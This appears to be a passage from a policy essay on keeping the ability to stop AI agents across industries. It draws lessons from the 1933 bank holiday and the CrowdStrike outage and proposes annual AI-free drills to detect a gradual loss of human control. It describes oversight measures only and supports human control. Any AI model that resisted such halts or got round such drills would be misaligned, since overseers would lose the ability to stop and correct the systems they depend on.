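Societies have sometimes stopped systems they badly needed. In March 1933, as depositors across the United States tried to withdraw their money, President Roosevelt closed every bank for a week. Officials let the soundest banks reopen first, and people soon returned much of the cash they had taken out. The shutdown was bearable partly because it was short and people could still use the cash they had. It also caused less new disruption than it might seem, since many banks had already closed.

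An unplanned stop can be far worse. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines needed about five days to return to normal. A company that plans to stop its agents should therefore plan how to restart them and who will do their work in the meantime.

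How much a halt disrupts depends partly on choices made years earlier. Reid and colleagues suggest that companies reserve some decisions for humans so that staff keep their skills. If the snack maker's staff still handled 5% of its orders, they could keep its most important suppliers going during a halt. But those staff cost money every day and may not be needed for years, so a firm under pressure from competitors will be tempted to let them go. As with check-ins, a rule for every firm would remove that temptation, at least within one country.

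Since March 2025, financial regulators have required large British banks to show that they can keep their most important services within set limits during a severe disruption. A similar rule for AI could require companies in essential industries to run for one day a year without their AI agents, and to use fewer agents if they cannot.

Such a drill could also help detect a slow loss of control, which a trading halt can't. A halt can be triggered by a price that falls 5% in five minutes, but not by a company losing 5% of its skilled buyers every year. If the drill cost the snack maker a day's sales in 2027 and a week's in 2030, its managers and the regulator would learn that stopping was getting harder while they could still do it. However, the snack maker might hold its drill on a quiet day, which would make stopping look easier than it usually is. And a drill at one company, while other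 companies' agents kept running, would reveal little about what would happen if they all had to stop at once.
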